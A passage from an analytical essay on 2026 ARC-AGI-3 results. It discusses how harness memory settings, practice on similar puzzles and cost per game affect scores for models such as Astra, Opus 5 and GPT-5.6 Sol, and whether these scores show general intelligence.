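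The causes of the jumps in 2026 are much less clear. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's result to better logical reasoning, and noticed that the model translated games into algebra. Astra wrote itself compact notes, one of which recorded the turn number, the player's position, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. In a separate test, where Astra could also write and run programs, it wrote one program for the maze in tu93, another for combat and a third for the patrols, then checked its predictions against the game. Together these programs form a world model that Astra built during the game.

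These observations describe how the models play, not how the companies trained them. A new algorithm, new training environments and more compute could each have produced the same behaviour.

### Memory between moves

In July, Bigio and Sanders looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it only its earlier moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part too. When they turned on two ordinary settings, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

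The effect on Astra was just as large. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also criticises the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two results come from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large rise for two months.

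Adding memory raises the score by 37 points with the same model and games, but this is weaker support for the conceptual explanation than it first appears. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept, so the plain harness took away something they normally have. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also do badly, and that would not show that people in general lack memory.

The Provider Adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people. ARC Prize still has a reason to keep the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to manage with only the notes it chooses to keep.

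Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. A team at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. In the first game, people had done much of the work the test was supposed to measure. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepts general settings open to every user.

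### Practice on similar puzzles

By Chollet's definition, a fair measure has to account for everything a system practised beforehand. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves in the game. If a laboratory had trained a model on a million similar games, the model might need very few moves to learn another, and it would get the same score as a model that needed equally few moves but had never seen such a game. A system can therefore get a perfect score even if it learns quite inefficiently.

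Models appear to have practised on the older puzzles. ARC-AGI represents colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used this code in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC-AGI. The foundation believes that companies had trained their models on many similar puzzles, deliberately or not. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning, and a company can repeat this millions of times.

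The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make this harder. It published only 25 games and kept 110 back, 55 of which it uses to test companies' models. The hidden games are more difficult and have few rules in common with the public ones. But the format is public, and a company can still create games of the same general kind.

Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was still in development after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, where its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on that type of game, but his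 test cannot show what Anthropic used.

If practice explains part of the rise, that part supports the environmental explanation. It would resemble AdA's success in new worlds of the kind it had trained on.

### The cost of a solution

Higher spending per puzzle does not explain the progress. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) compares two models that scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1. An early version of o3 cost $200 per puzzle, and Gemini 3 Pro, less than a year later, cost about 49 cents. With the Standard harness, Astra's best score also came from its cheapest run. But prices are only a rough guide to compute, and they leave out most of what a company spent on training.

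Astra uses fewer moves than people, which is how ARC Prize chose to measure efficiency, but it still costs much more. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they solved it.

A very different design shows how much the learner can matter when compute is scarce. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. The best systems at launch scored lower on the official test, though that test uses different puzzles. AlexNot's designers built in ways of recognising the kinds of pattern that these puzzles use, so in Chollet's terms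 they supplied some of the skill as prior knowledge.

### Is the top model generally intelligent?

ARC Prize does not think its test can establish this. It wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry, that Chollet's tests in general may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

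The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also disputes that Astra is AGI. He has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples and become unreliable beyond them. Opus 5's results on Witness fit this argument, but Astra's near-perfect score on hidden games is harder to explain, unless OpenAI trained Astra on games much closer to the hidden ones than outsiders know.

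Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the games, like Go, are closed worlds from which we can learn nothing about the open one. This reply is weaker than it was for Go, because AlphaGo's designers knew the rules and ARC-AGI-3 players have to discover them. It is still reasonable, because players can rely on the rules they discover not to change.

The strong environmental explanation is harder to defend. Its supporters might have expected a machine without a body to lack the basic grasp of objects and movement that the games require. Models trained on digital data now use that knowledge at least as efficiently as the median successful tester. Supporters can still argue that games made of a few coloured squares require very little of this knowledge, and that the real test is whether a machine can work in a kitchen.

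GPT-6.2 has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Fable 5.2 is close behind, yet both fell short in Hong's trial on Epoch AI's own work. This gap between test scores and performance at ordinary work is a reason to take the test's limits seriously.
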